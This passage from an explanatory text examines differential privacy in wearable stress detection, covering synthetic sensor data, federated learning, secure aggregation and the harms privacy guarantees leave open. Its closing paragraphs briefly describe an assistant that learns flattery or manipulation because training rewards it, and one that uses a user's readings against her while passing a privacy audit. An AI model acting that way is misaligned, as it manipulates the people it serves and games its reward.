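Good accuracy at a small ε is therefore possible when the privacy budget covers a single click, but protecting a whole person still reduces accuracy a great deal. Removing unusual users lets the method add less noise, but it always excludes anyone whose adjustment resembles those of fewer than half of the other users in the sample. If the migraine patients' reactions to the flashing screen set them apart in this way, their data would have no effect on the training. None of these experiments used bodily signals, which are noisier than clicks even before privacy noise is added.

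### Private stress detection

Some researchers have tried to make the stress decoder itself private. Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, used WESAD, a public dataset of 15 people who wore sensors during a stress test, an amusing film and a neutral period. They trained a private generator to invent realistic wrist-sensor recordings, then trained a decoder on its output. The table compares the decoder's accuracy with that of an earlier private method:

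| ε | Earlier method | Lange and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 78.2% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

About 70% of the data came from periods without stress, so a program that never reported stress would be right about 70% of the time. At the strictest setting, the earlier method was barely more accurate than that. The invented recordings clearly helped, but the study's definition of privacy covers single data points, not whole people. Each person supplied about 36 minutes of data, which the researchers cut into overlapping one-minute windows. If each window counts as one data point, a privacy budget of 0.1 per window adds up to about 7 for a person with about 70 windows.

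Differential privacy also conflicts with personal calibration. Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, trained decoders on the chest-sensor recordings from WESAD to distinguish the same three states. Depending on the sensors, accuracy was between 55% and 83% for people whose data was not used in training, and above 99% when the training data included other recordings of the same person. Since everyone took part in one session, some of the gap may come from the conditions that day. But a calibrated decoder works well because it depends heavily on one person's data, and differential privacy is designed to prevent such dependence. The company could resolve the conflict by training a general decoder with differential privacy and keeping each user's calibration on her own device.

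### Keeping the readings on the device

With on-device processing, the wristband or phone runs the decoder and sends out only a stress score, or nothing. This keeps the raw heartbeat data private, but a year of timestamped scores can still show when someone sleeps, exercises or gets upset.

Federated learning lets many devices train a shared model without sending their data. Each device trains a copy on its own readings and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them. The changes can still reveal something about the readings, so developers often add differential privacy.

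In secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a random number, which one device adds to its report and the other subtracts. If Ana's score is 0.7, Ben's is 0.4 and the random number is 5.2, Ana's device sends 5.9 and Ben's sends −4.8. The server can add these to get the total, 1.1, but can't read either score.

These methods also have drawbacks. According to *The Transition from Centralized Machine Learning to Federated Learning for Mental Health* (2025), one federated stress detector for WESAD was less accurate than a decoder trained on all the data in one place. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, a model trained with federated learning and randomised response to detect high blood pressure became less accurate as ε got smaller, particularly at recognising healthy people. Secure aggregation makes it harder to defend against flooding, because a company that sees only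 totals can't look for accounts that always react together.

### Harms outside the guarantee

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from a result, but it doesn't require that anyone agreed to supply the data. An employer could force warehouse workers to wear sensors and publish only differentially private averages. The workers would still be under surveillance, with no acceptable way to refuse.

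Central privacy also doesn't protect people from whoever holds their raw readings. A dishonest company could sell the readings before adding noise, and a hacker could steal them. Local privacy removes this danger but makes manipulation by users easier, so the company's choice between the two depends partly on whether it or its users are more likely to cheat.

Differential privacy leaves facts about whole groups visible by design. If private averages show that night-shift nurses are severely stressed, an insurer could raise premiums for all of them, including those who have never worn a wristband. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, examined a related risk by training language models on regional averages from the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. An attacker with access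 to a trained model could often tell which region a set of answers came from.

Qi and colleagues tried to hide this by adding noise to the averaged answers themselves. The strength of the protection depends on the privacy budget, ε. For a question with four possible answers, randomised response with ε = 9 changes fewer than one answer in 2,000, so it would probably leave all 1,500 of their training examples unchanged. Stronger noise would hide more about each region but also remove more of what the model was supposed to learn.

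Differential privacy also doesn't stop the assistant from manipulating people. If flattery calms most users, it raises the average score with or without added noise, so training still rewards it. Noise in a private reward model can also increase the risk of over-optimisation. In a simulation with ε = 1 and strong optimisation pressure, Cho and Sun compared their method, which uses a private reward model, with one that adds noise while training the AI directly. With only 100 comparisons to learn from, their AI fell short of the best possible result by 0.32, compared with 0.18 for the other method, because training amplified errors in the reward model. With 1,000 comparisons, the shortfalls were 0.07 and 0.09 respectively.

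An assistant can also use a person's readings against her without revealing them to anyone else. If it runs entirely on her phone, no information about her leaves the device, and the assistant would pass a privacy audit.
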